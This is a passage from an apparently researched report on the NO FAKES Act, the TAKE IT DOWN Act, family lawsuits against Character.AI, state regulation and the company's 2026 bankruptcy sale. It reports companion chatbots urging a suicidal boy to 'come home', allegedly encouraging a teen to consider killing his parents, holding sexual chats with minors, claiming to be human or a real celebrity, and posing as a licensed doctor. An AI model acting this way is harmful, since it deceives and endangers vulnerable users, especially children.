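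The right would be a kind of property, but a living person could not sell it, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. The person could only license it, for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval, last at most five years, and end when the person turns 18. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from these rules.

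The actor who played the starship captain could therefore license her voice to a chatbot company but could not give it up permanently, which some state laws might allow. The description of uses would also help her. If the licence covers "conversations about the film and its story", a romantic scene with a fifteen-year-old is probably an unauthorised use, and she could sue over it without showing how much money she lost. A well-advised company would try to write the description as broadly as possible.

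When a licence ends, the company may keep using replicas it has already made, within the licence's terms. This makes sense for films, which might otherwise need re-editing every ten years. A chatbot speaks new sentences in every conversation, so its owner would probably need a new licence to continue, but the bill doesn't address that case.

After a person dies, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that they or their licensees used the voice or likeness publicly in the previous two years. The committee made this much easier for performers' families to show by counting the sale of any recording or film in which the person is recognisable. James Earl Jones died in September 2024, so his family would have the right to his voice until 2034. They could then renew it twelve times, until 2094, as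 long as *Star Wars* is still on sale.

Families of people who were not performers would usually lose the right after ten years. If the person died ten or more years before the bill became law, the family would have the right only if it registered soon after the law took effect and could show recent public use. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could presumably do so and keep the right until 2038. Drew Crecente, whose daughter died in 2006, might have to argue that his nonprofit's use of her picture counts as use in commerce.

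### A chatbot that only writes

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must be part of a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission, and must either show something the person never did or materially change the character of a real performance.

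This definition does not cover a chatbot that imitates someone only in writing. The chatbot's replies may be full of the person's opinions, memories and favourite expressions, but they are neither a voice nor a visual likeness. Although the definition includes transmissions, the thing transmitted must still be a voice or a likeness. Adding a real photograph to the chatbot's page would probably not change this, because the photograph is not newly created by a computer.

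The chatbot of Jennifer Crecente used her name and photograph and replied in text, so the bill would probably not have covered it even if she had died a year earlier. In the case of the unlicensed Taylor Swift chatbots on Meta's apps, the definition easily covers the realistic pictures of Swift in lingerie, but not the messages in which a chatbot insisted it was Swift and invited a man to visit. Meta could have complied by blocking only the pictures.

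This is much narrower than what some courts have protected. Samsung's robot did not look realistic, yet Vanna White won because the advertisement reminded people of her. The Beijing court considered Mr He's name and character traits as well as his face. There is good reason for the bill to be narrower, because a federal right against written imitation could reach novels, comedy sketches and fan fiction. It would come close to the right Judge Kozinski warned about, a right to stop anyone from reminding the public of you. State laws on the use of a person's name would still apply to text chatbots, since the bill overrides state claims only where they concern digital replicas.

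However, the definition doesn't cover most of the behaviour that matters in AI characters. A company worried about the actor who played the captain could give the captain a different synthetic voice and replace her portrait with a cartoon, which isn't highly realistic, without changing the captain's conversation with the boy about self-harm.

Even if the captain kept the actor's cloned voice, the company could argue that the bill doesn't apply. The bill covers replicas that someone displays, transmits or otherwise makes available to the public, and each of the captain's replies is for one listener. The actor would answer that the company offers her voice to anyone who opens the app. Her argument is probably stronger, because a service can reach the public one customer at a time, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

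### Tools and the companies that make them

The bill would make people liable for publishing unauthorised replicas and, separately, for supplying tools that make them. A tool is covered if its maker primarily designed it to produce unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone promotes it for that purpose. A model built to sing like Arijit Singh would be covered. A program that clones whatever recording the user uploads probably wouldn't be, unless its maker advertised it with celebrities' names. The Bombay High Court took a stricter view in Singh's case, where Justice Chagla objected to companies offering such tools without the celebrity's permission.

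Makers of all other tools get a safe harbour, so a company would not be liable for the replicas people make with its general-purpose product merely because it supplied the product. OpenAI supports the bill, as Scherer (2026) reports in *NO FAKES Act clears US Senate Judiciary Committee on voice vote*. The safe harbour may be part of the reason, since it would protect the company as the supplier of models like GPT-4o and Sora 2.

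A company that publishes a replica itself has less protection, because it would be liable if it knew the person had not agreed or deliberately avoided finding out. The Meta employee who built two Swift chatbots presumably knew whether Swift had consented. But a company that doesn't count as an online service under the bill would not be liable if it removed a replica as soon as it practically could after learning of it.

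Another provision of the bill helps developers who try to prevent replicas. A developer's voluntary use of a filter or similar tool, such as one that checks a chatbot's voice against recordings of famous actors, would not by itself prove that the developer knew about a particular violation. The music publishers had cited Anthropic's guardrails as evidence of such knowledge.

But it would not have to. The bill contains no general duty to look for replicas and would not require a developer to keep a model-level control such as GPT-4o's list of approved voices. OpenAI's safeguard already goes further than the bill would, because it also protects people who have never heard of it.

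### What Suno might take from a singer

Music generators are a difficult case for all these laws. Suno produces complete songs, with vocals, from a written request. The major record companies sued it in June 2024, alleging that it had copied their recordings to train its model. The songwriter Jason Isbell and the Elvis Presley estate have since brought identity claims against Suno, which concern whether the model has taken something from the singer rather than who owns the recordings.

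The difference matters because singers often don't own their recordings. A record company could license its whole catalogue to Suno at a price it was happy with, while a singer in that catalogue had to compete with a machine that sounds like her. A copyright claim would not help her if she had signed the recordings away. Even if she still owned them, copyright in a recording doesn't stop anyone from making a new one that sounds the same, as *Midler* and the Lovo case showed.

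The NO FAKES Act would protect the sound of a singer's voice, but not other traits listeners might recognise in the songs, such as an accent, a way of holding back before the last line of a verse, or a habit of writing about small-town bars. If Suno produced a song that listeners readily identified as Isbell's singing, that song would be a digital replica. A song with his kind of story and phrasing in a stranger's voice would not be, however many of his records the model had learned from.

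Suno itself would probably be safe even in the first case, since people use it for many purposes and nobody designed it to copy Isbell. He would have to pursue whoever released the song, or send notices to the services that host it. Tennessee's rule on tools is similarly limited because it also depends on the software's main purpose. A claim that a general model's developer took a singer's identity during training must therefore rely mostly on older publicity and false-endorsement law, or on copyright.

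Blocking singers' names would not fully prevent music models from imitating them. An image model produced Mario from the prompt "videogame, plumber", and a music model might similarly imitate one particular singer when given a few words about a weary Southern voice and an acoustic guitar.

The bill covers only conduct after it becomes law, so it would not help claims over songs that Suno's users have already made. Presley died in 1977, so his estate could hold the new right until 2047 if it registered and kept renewing.

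### Taking a replica down and putting it back

Most people who object to a replica would send the platform a notice, as copyright owners do now, rather than sue. The notice would have to identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. The platform would then have to remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible.

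A video site or social network would also have to remove later copies of the same file. It would recognise exact copies automatically by their digital fingerprint, a short code computed from each file. This would fix one weakness of copyright takedowns, which do not stop another user from posting the same thing an hour later. The rule would work well against a single fake video that thousands of people repost, but it would do very little about a talking AI character, because each sentence the character speaks is a new recording with a new fingerprint.

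The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that she and Coons added this option in 2026 to protect free speech. It is much harder to use than a copyright counter-notice. The poster has to sign it by hand in front of a notary, give a name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and explain under penalty of perjury why the material is lawful. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the material, and it may choose not to restore it.

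Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the facts in good faith would count as knowing misrepresentation. This penalty should make a celebrity's lawyers think before reporting an obvious parody. But a student who files a careless counter-notice would also risk $25,000, while the minimum award against her for posting the video is $5,000, so most students would accept the video's removal.

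A person who sends a notice can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the platform identify the poster. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue it, and no judge needs to consider whether the video was lawful. A politician could use this to find an anonymous satirist as easily as a victim could find an anonymous harasser.

### What a violation would cost

The minimum awards depend on who published the replica. A plaintiff who proves larger losses, or profits the defendant made from the replica, gets those instead.

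| Defendant | Minimum award for publishing a replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company or organisation | $25,000 per work |

A service that ignored the rules would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 displays of one video, which a popular clip could get in less than a minute. Judges could add punitive damages for wilful violations, and a winning plaintiff would also recover her legal fees. Recovering fees could matter more than the minimum award to someone who isn't rich, because a lawyer is more likely to take a $5,000 case if the other side has to pay.

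In copyright law, the "work" is the film that a company copied, however many chats follow, but the NO FAKES Act counts each work that contains the replica. If a company knowingly published 1,000 recordings of a captain character with the actor's cloned voice, she could ask for $25 million. It is less clear whether a live reply that nobody records counts as a work.

Labelling a fake "AI-generated" or "unofficial" would not be a defence. That is sensible for the person depicted, because a labelled fake can still humiliate her, but it also means that a developer gains little under this bill from being honest with its users. The main exception covers documentaries and historical works, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part.

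The committee also added a defence for companies that publish a replica resembling a real person purely by coincidence. It applies only if the person is not publicly recognised or her voice or likeness has no commercial value. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have defeated a claim by Scarlett Johansson simply by showing that Sky's resemblance to her was accidental, but she would still have had to prove that Sky was readily identifiable as her and that OpenAI knew it.

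### The Senate vote and the argument over satire

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Its supporters included Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology companies (S&P Global, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had urged the committee not to advance the bill, saying it would "make it easier to suppress commentary, satire and other lawful speech". FIRE, a free-speech organisation, has also opposed the bill as a threat to expression. Three Republicans on the committee raised similar concerns, including Ted Cruz, who asked whether the bill protected parody well enough (Complete Music Update, 2026).

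The bill exempts news, documentaries, historical and biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and brief or negligible uses, but none of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. As written, they would allow a classroom film in which King explains the Montgomery bus boycott. They would also allow a sketch that mocks a president without his consent, which Sora's opt-in rule prevented.

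A platform has to decide within days whether to remove a reported video, and it has much more to lose by leaving the video up than by taking it down. Suppose a student posts an AI video in which a senator sings about his campaign donors. If the senator's staff report it, the platform can remove it without penalty or keep it and risk at least $25,000. The exception for satire would protect the student in court, but the video may stay down until long after the election. The EFF's objection is therefore stronger against the takedown procedure than against the right itself.

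On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz, who had supported the bill in committee that summer, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on Politico's reporting, he said the bill wasn't ready and asked whether it might cover the AI-generated images that Donald Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion. He offered to work with Blackburn on the bill.

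The Onion's written jokes would be safe, because text is outside the definition. A realistic AI video of a politician might be safe, depending on whether a judge accepted it as "bona fide" satire. Trump's images might qualify too, although some people share such images without making it obvious that they are joking.

Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons said that after hearings, technical advice and committee work, it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The bill might not cover some scams, which weakens Blackburn's argument. A fraudster who put a cloned film star in a public advertisement would violate it, but one who telephoned a grandmother in her grandson's voice would arguably not have made anything available to the public.

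Blackburn has also tried to make the bill part of a larger package. Her spokesperson described a plan to combine it with the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and limits on state AI laws, according to ArcaMax. The package's provisions on children would help the boy and his parents more than its provisions on replicas. Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story.

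### People whose faces have no market value

Congress has already passed one law about AI fakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz wrote and Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* describes how Senator Cory Booker blocked Cruz's request for unanimous consent in 2024. Cruz later blocked Blackburn's request in the same way.

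Unlike a property right, the act's protection can't be licensed to a company or inherited. The person in the picture reports the image, and the platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. She doesn't need to own anything, show that her face is worth money or hire a lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply, and prosecutors can charge the person who published the image.

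This law is more useful than the NO FAKES Act for a fifteen-year-old girl whose classmate posts a fake nude picture of her. She mostly wants the picture gone, and the NO FAKES Act has no fixed deadline for removal. Her parents could also sue the classmate under that act for at least $5,000, but he probably has no money.

The NO FAKES Act would cover many fakes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office gives the example of a Baltimore school principal whose voice someone faked in a recording that seemed to catch him making racist remarks. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not cover the recording because it contained nothing sexual. The principal was not a celebrity, and many state publicity laws would have been a poor fit because nobody was using his voice to sell anything. He would have a claim under the NO FAKES Act, and a platform would have to remove the recording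 once he sent a proper notice.

The bill may still fail to protect people like him, because a replica has to be "readily identifiable" and the bill doesn't specify who must be able to identify it. The principal's pupils and colleagues would recognize his voice, but most of the country would not. If judges required wide recognition, the right would in practice protect mostly famous people, though its supporters describe it as a right for everyone.

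| Example | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic fake nude of a pupil on a social network | Yes | Yes |
| A principal's cloned voice making racist remarks in a viral recording | No | Yes, if he is readily identifiable |
| A grandson's cloned voice in one fraudulent phone call | No | Probably not |
| A text chatbot of a murdered teenager, with her real photograph | No | Probably not |
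| A licensed voice that gives a boy bad advice about self-harm | No | Only if the licence excluded such conversations, and only the actor could sue |

The ability to license a right is valuable to actors but of little use to most other people, who are more likely to give a licence away than to sell one. An app could ask everyone who records a voice message to sign a ten-year licence for "personalised audio features", and many would agree without reading it. The bill's requirement for a specific description gives them some protection, and its requirement for court approval gives children considerably more. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this problem because it gives people nothing they could sign away in advance.

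The NO FAKES Act would also let record companies sue on their own behalf over replicas of singers they have under exclusive contract, even if the singer is happy for fans to make songs with her voice.

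## Family lawsuits, state regulators and the sale of Character.AI, October 2024–December 2026

Parents suing over what a chatbot told their child have relied on older product liability and negligence law. None of the voice and likeness bills would allow such a suit. Megan Garcia brought the best-known case. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, at fourteen.

He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mostly one that played Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes a romantic and sexual relationship with the chatbot and says he died after a mental breakdown closely tied to it. Garcia said he had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. Shortly before he died, he wrote to the chatbot that he could come home to it, and it urged him to do so.

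In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men that August. Her case closely resembles the invented case of the boy and the starship captain, because somebody else owned the character but the owner's rights had nothing to do with the harm.

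### A defective product or protected speech?

Garcia's main theory was that the app was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. She also claimed negligence and failure to warn, alleging that the company knew about the dangers to children and did not tell their parents. She said the app as a whole was defective because it did little to check ages, and its chatbots claimed to be human and held sexual conversations with children.

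The company replied that an app made of words is not a product. Courts had often taken that view of books. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia, although two readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia's product claims to continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. This distinction is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to the way a chatbot talks. If the Daenerys character begs a boy not to leave her, her plea expresses an idea, but it also results from how the company chose to train the model.

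The company also relied on the First Amendment, comparing its chatbots to songs, films and games, whose makers have usually defeated lawsuits over suicides. It argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech, because the company had not shown why a language model's sentences should qualify.

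Character.AI relied on its users' right to listen, which spared it the awkward claim that it was the speaker. If the replies are the company's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it, and a studio can more easily argue that the company itself infringed the copyright in a character. The company could instead attribute the replies to its users, but it would then have to explain why they wrote none of the words. It did not use Section 230 as a defence at this stage.

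Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally caused emotional distress. Like the judge in the voice actors' case against Lovo, she had to assume that Garcia's account was true. Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the app caused her son's death.

### The owner of Daenerys

HBO made *Game of Thrones* from novels by George R. R. Martin. Neither appears to have taken any public action over the chatbot, although Martin had joined other novelists in suing OpenAI over their books in 2023. Character.AI removed its Daenerys and Harry Potter chatbots around the time of Garcia's lawsuit. HBO's parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, also controls the *Harry Potter* films, so it may have complained privately. Character.AI could equally have removed Daenerys because the character had suddenly become notorious.

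HBO would have had a fairly strong claim long before Setzer died. If it had made that claim in 2022, he might never have used this chatbot, but he might also have found the same character under another name or become attached to one nobody owned. HBO had no legal reason to ask for age checks, whereas Garcia's case depended on the lack of them.

Other families sued after Garcia did. In one Texas case, according to AI News, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old with autism to consider murdering his parents for restricting his screen time. In another, the family of an 11-year-old girl said that sexualised chatbot content had influenced her behaviour. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms.

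The settlements presumably gave the families money and spared them a trial about their children's private messages. They may also include promises about the product, but outsiders can't check. The music publishers did better here, because their agreement with Anthropic is a public court order that covers future models. The settlements also ended the best chance of an appeals court ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Other families can cite Conway's decision, but no other judge has to follow it.

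### Which pressure came before which change

Character.AI made many safety changes in these years, and most of them came soon after somebody had complained.

| Period | Pressure on Character.AI | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | A pop-up with a suicide helpline, reminders about time spent, and stricter settings for minors |
| December 2024 | The Texas families' lawsuit | A separate model for teenagers |
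| August–November 2025 | A letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, more family lawsuits, the ParentsTogether study, Disney's letter, and California's companion-chatbot law | Removal of Disney's characters, a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, and new age checks |
| January–September 2026 | The Kentucky and Pennsylvania cases, and negotiations with other states | More help for users who mention self-harm, and more monitoring of conversations |

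The first row shows why timing can mislead. Character.AI announced those features on the day Garcia sued, but it was probably working on them already, because a new safety system takes more than a day to build. The company may have known that the lawsuit was coming, in which case the threat of it helped to cause the change, or it may have brought forward an announcement it was going to make anyway.

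The ban of autumn 2025 is even harder to explain, because so many parties were pressing the company at once. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company announced the ban on October 29 and planned to enforce it by November 25. The law firm Morrison Foerster suspected that lawyers were behind it, because it came shortly after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. But it also came a month after Disney's letter and sixteen days after California's governor signed the companion-chatbot law, so the same reasoning supports at least three explanations.

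Disney's letter is an unlikely cause of the ban. Character.AI's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not studios. The ban applied to every character, and the company had already given Disney what it asked for. Kentucky quoted the letter against Character.AI, but only in January 2026, after the ban had taken effect.

Lawsuits and regulators were evidently enough to make OpenAI also restrict its service for teenagers, even though no studio's characters were involved. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

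Character.AI could also keep most of its audience despite the ban, provided that users' declared ages were roughly right. According to figures that state attorneys general took from the company's own records, people had opened more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025. Just under 10 per cent of those accounts, or more than 2.1 million, had a declared age under 18.

Character.AI's age checks probably did not keep minors out of open-ended chats. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the checks as soon as the company announced them. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still reach these chats by entering a false birthdate. It also objects to Stories, a feature still open to minors in which users set up scenes, some romantic or violent, between chatbots.

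### What California requires of a companion chatbot

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer-service bots or most video game characters. Companies that run the chatbots it covers must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referring the user to a crisis service.

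If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and can recover legal fees. The parents in the captain example had no guaranteed minimum award, but in California they now have one, slightly higher than the $750 minimum a studio can claim for an infringed film. They would still have to show that the violation injured their son. The law applies equally to the captain, a licensed Rey and an art teacher somebody made up.

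Its main weakness is the word "knows", which discourages companies from checking ages carefully. A company takes on duties towards every child it identifies, but can say it was unaware if it accepts any birthdate. The music publishers created a similar problem by using Anthropic's guardrails as evidence of what it knew.

Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors, which the law does not require. The law may still have made teenagers less attractive as customers, since each one brought extra duties and a possible lawsuit.

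### Kentucky's cartoon characters and Pennsylvania's doctor

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas on January 8, 2026, a day after news of the family settlements. Its attorney general accused them of unfair and deceptive practices and of selling a dangerous product. The complaint names chatbots based on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* as examples of what drew children in. The owners of those programmes could have had the chatbots removed, but Kentucky did not need rights to the characters to object to them.

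Much of the complaint is about what the founders knew. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release because of safety concerns. They then left to start a company, and Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that they wanted to "launch as fast as we can". In a safety case, this history could help show that the company took the risk deliberately, though it would matter little to a studio suing over copyright.

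Pennsylvania used a narrower law in May 2026, when its State Board of Medicine went to court because a Character.AI character had allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. The board controls who may claim to practise medicine, which gives it something like a rights holder's interest in the title "doctor", even though nobody owns a generic doctor. Because the licensing rules exist to protect patients, patients benefit from that interest more directly than children benefit from Disney's interest in Rey.

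Several other states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia's lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they had negotiated with the company over terms for addressing the problems they found, but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

### Disney hires the staff

Disney had appointed Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first company-wide chief technology officer, and he officially joined ten days before the filing. Lang (2026) reports in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* that 66 of Character.AI's roughly 86 employees were to follow him, and that Disney planned to spend about $180 million over three years, or roughly $2.7 million per person, to pay and retain them.

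Disney separately offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain claims belonging to the company. Under the licence, Disney can use the technology indefinitely, and so can whoever buys the platform. The $20 million is one-ninth of what Disney would pay for the people.

The company's announcement does not list the claims. When a bankrupt company sells claims, it sells its right to sue. Buyers sometimes acquire claims that the company might have against them, or against employees they have hired, so that creditors cannot use those claims later. Without such a sale, creditors might ask whether Character.AI got a fair price when most of its staff left for Disney.

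Google had done something similar in August 2024, when it rehired the founders, took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models and left the company with the app and most of its legal problems. Garcia sued Google anyway, and Conway allowed the main claims against it to continue. Disney's arrangement, unlike Google's, involved a bankruptcy court.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI said that high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form. Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, spoke of "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News.

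Legal action by families and states was only one cause of the bankruptcy of Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs were enormous, but that by the company's own account the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The models were expensive to run, revenue was low, and cheaper versions of the product did not close the gap. AI News reported in 2025 that the company still spent millions of dollars a month on operations after it began using other developers' open models.

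Disney may have influenced the decision to file for bankruptcy. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, summarises a *Wired* report that Disney asked Character.AI to go bankrupt so that Disney could buy what it wanted without inheriting the lawsuits. According to *Wired*, Disney particularly wanted the company's trust and safety technology, which detects and blocks harmful conversations. Park adds that the exact details of Disney's proposal were unconfirmed.

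*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that Character.AI published, makes the report more plausible. It refers to a services agreement, dated September 18, between Disney and the company, with an attached agreement on exclusivity and prepayment. The two companies were therefore working together more than three weeks before the filing. This does not prove that Disney asked for the bankruptcy, because a company that was running out of money had good reason to file anyway, and a buyer that knew this would want to be ready.

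If *Wired* is right about the technology, Disney could use it to make its own talking characters safer, which might benefit children who talk to an official Rey. The licence would not help children on Character.AI. The platform keeps the same filters but loses most of the people who know how they work, and staff must adjust those filters whenever users find a new word for self-harm.

### Who bought the platform

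On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million for its consumer app and user data. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had been formed a day earlier. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge would not approve the bid without disclosure, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund that the firm manages.

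Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a much higher bid. Character.AI's own statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, website, apps, AI models and some other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence and claims for the $20 million it had offered.

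Both sales still need the approval of Judge Brendan Shannon, who has a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8. If he approves them, the company expects to complete both around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

### What injured families can still claim

When someone buys a whole company, its debts normally come with it. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets separately, "free and clear" of earlier claims. The buyer gets the app, and people with claims against the old company must seek payment from the proceeds of the sale.

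The filing also pauses most private lawsuits. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy come first, and the families share what is left with landlords, suppliers and everyone else with an unpaid bill. Suppose, hypothetically, that the lenders and costs take $14.7 million of the $44.7 million in cash from the two sales. If the remaining creditors, including the families, are owed $120 million, the $30 million left pays them 25 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $2 million claim gets $500,000. Insurance might pay some of the rest. Families who have already received their settlement money are probably unaffected.

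A family whose child came to harm before the sale would find it hard to sue Smirks and Pangs. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the Delaware court, held in 2003 that the buyer of the airline TWA did not inherit its employees' discrimination claims. People who never had a fair chance to object to a sale can sometimes still sue the buyer. In 2016 another appeals court let some drivers sue the new General Motors over ignition faults that the old company had known about and kept from them before its bankruptcy. Parents who have not yet seen their child's chats might make a similar argument.

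Even after the sale, families can still sue Google and the founders, who are not bankrupt, unless they have already settled with them. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in the bankruptcy of the drug company Purdue Pharma that a reorganisation plan cannot take away claims against parties that are not themselves bankrupt without the claimants' consent. If a chatbot harms a child in 2027, the new owner will be answerable for how it ran the service.

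Disney is in a much better position than the families. It also had a claim against Character.AI, but it got its characters removed without needing a payout and is now set to get the technology and most of the staff.

### The argument over the chats

The sale of Character.AI covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), a press release from Oregon's justice department, describes an objection by a coalition of more than 40 attorneys general, who said the buyer would have no duty to honour requests to delete the chats. The coalition had objected to Disney's licence earlier the same week.

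Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that, according to the states, these chats include sexual conversations with children and adults, and messages in which users told "therapist" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) adds that each chat is linked to a user's profile, and that the data include risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. An advertiser or blackmailer with those scores could use them to find suicidal teenagers, just as a safety team could.

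The states argue, in part, that the auction breaks a promise in Character.AI's privacy policy, which told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Bankruptcy law adds safeguards, including an independent privacy ombudsman, when a company has told customers that it will not transfer their data to outsiders. But Bot Mutiny found that Character.AI's policy made no such promise about transfers and said the opposite. If so, the company had kept open the possibility of transferring users' data along with the business.

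Character.AI says it is not selling to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs will run the platform, and the data will move with it so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Some users are attached to their characters and would lose those characters if the judge blocked the transfer completely. An option to delete everything before the sale, which the states requested in October, would protect the other users.

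The company also says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer, a real concession that it made after the states objected. But it can exclude only the children it can identify. The states say it had no adequate age verification from 2022 to 2025, so its records probably list many children as adults. The company's statement also does not make clear whether "under-18 users" includes people who were under 18 when they wrote their messages, such as someone who told a chatbot about self-harm at sixteen, in 2023, and is now an adult.

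### Which restrictions survive the sale

In a 28-page notice in October, the states had listed nine conditions for any buyer and attached the Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Texas complaints (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). They wanted age checks that don't rely on a birthdate the user types in, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. Other conditions covered privacy, advertising, training on users' chats, deletion before any sale, and misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human.

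The conditions were broader than anything a studio had asked of Character.AI, and almost all of them would protect people regardless of which character they talked to. But the notice was not binding and only warned the court and possible buyers. The states also pointed out that the ban on open-ended chats for minors was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it.

| Restriction | Can the new owner drop it? |
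|---|---|
| Removal of Disney's characters | Yes, but Disney could sue over new copies |
| Ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Yes, unless a court order, a settlement or a new law requires it |
| California's rules on crisis procedures and break reminders | No, for users in California |
| The states' nine conditions | They do not apply unless the judge orders them, the buyer agrees to them, or existing law already requires them |

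The removal of Disney's characters was voluntary too, and neither company has announced a binding agreement about it. Smirks and Pangs can edit the blocklists like any other part of the app, but the sale does not give the new owner a right to copy Rey. Disney is receiving a licence from Character.AI, and there is no sign that it is giving one in return. If Rey returns to the app, the new owner commits a new infringement, and Disney can send the same letter again.

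Disney also has more reason to send the letter than before, because it is about to employ most of the people who built Character.AI, and an unlicensed Rey character could compete with whatever they make next. If the new owner lets fourteen-year-olds back into open-ended chats, their parents will have no comparable letter to send, though they can complain to a state attorney general or, after an injury, sue.

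Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. But it also has to earn back more than $32 million from a business that could not cover its costs, and teenagers who chat for hours are a tempting audience for advertisers. The company's promise would be much harder to abandon if it were in the judge's sale order rather than only in a press release.
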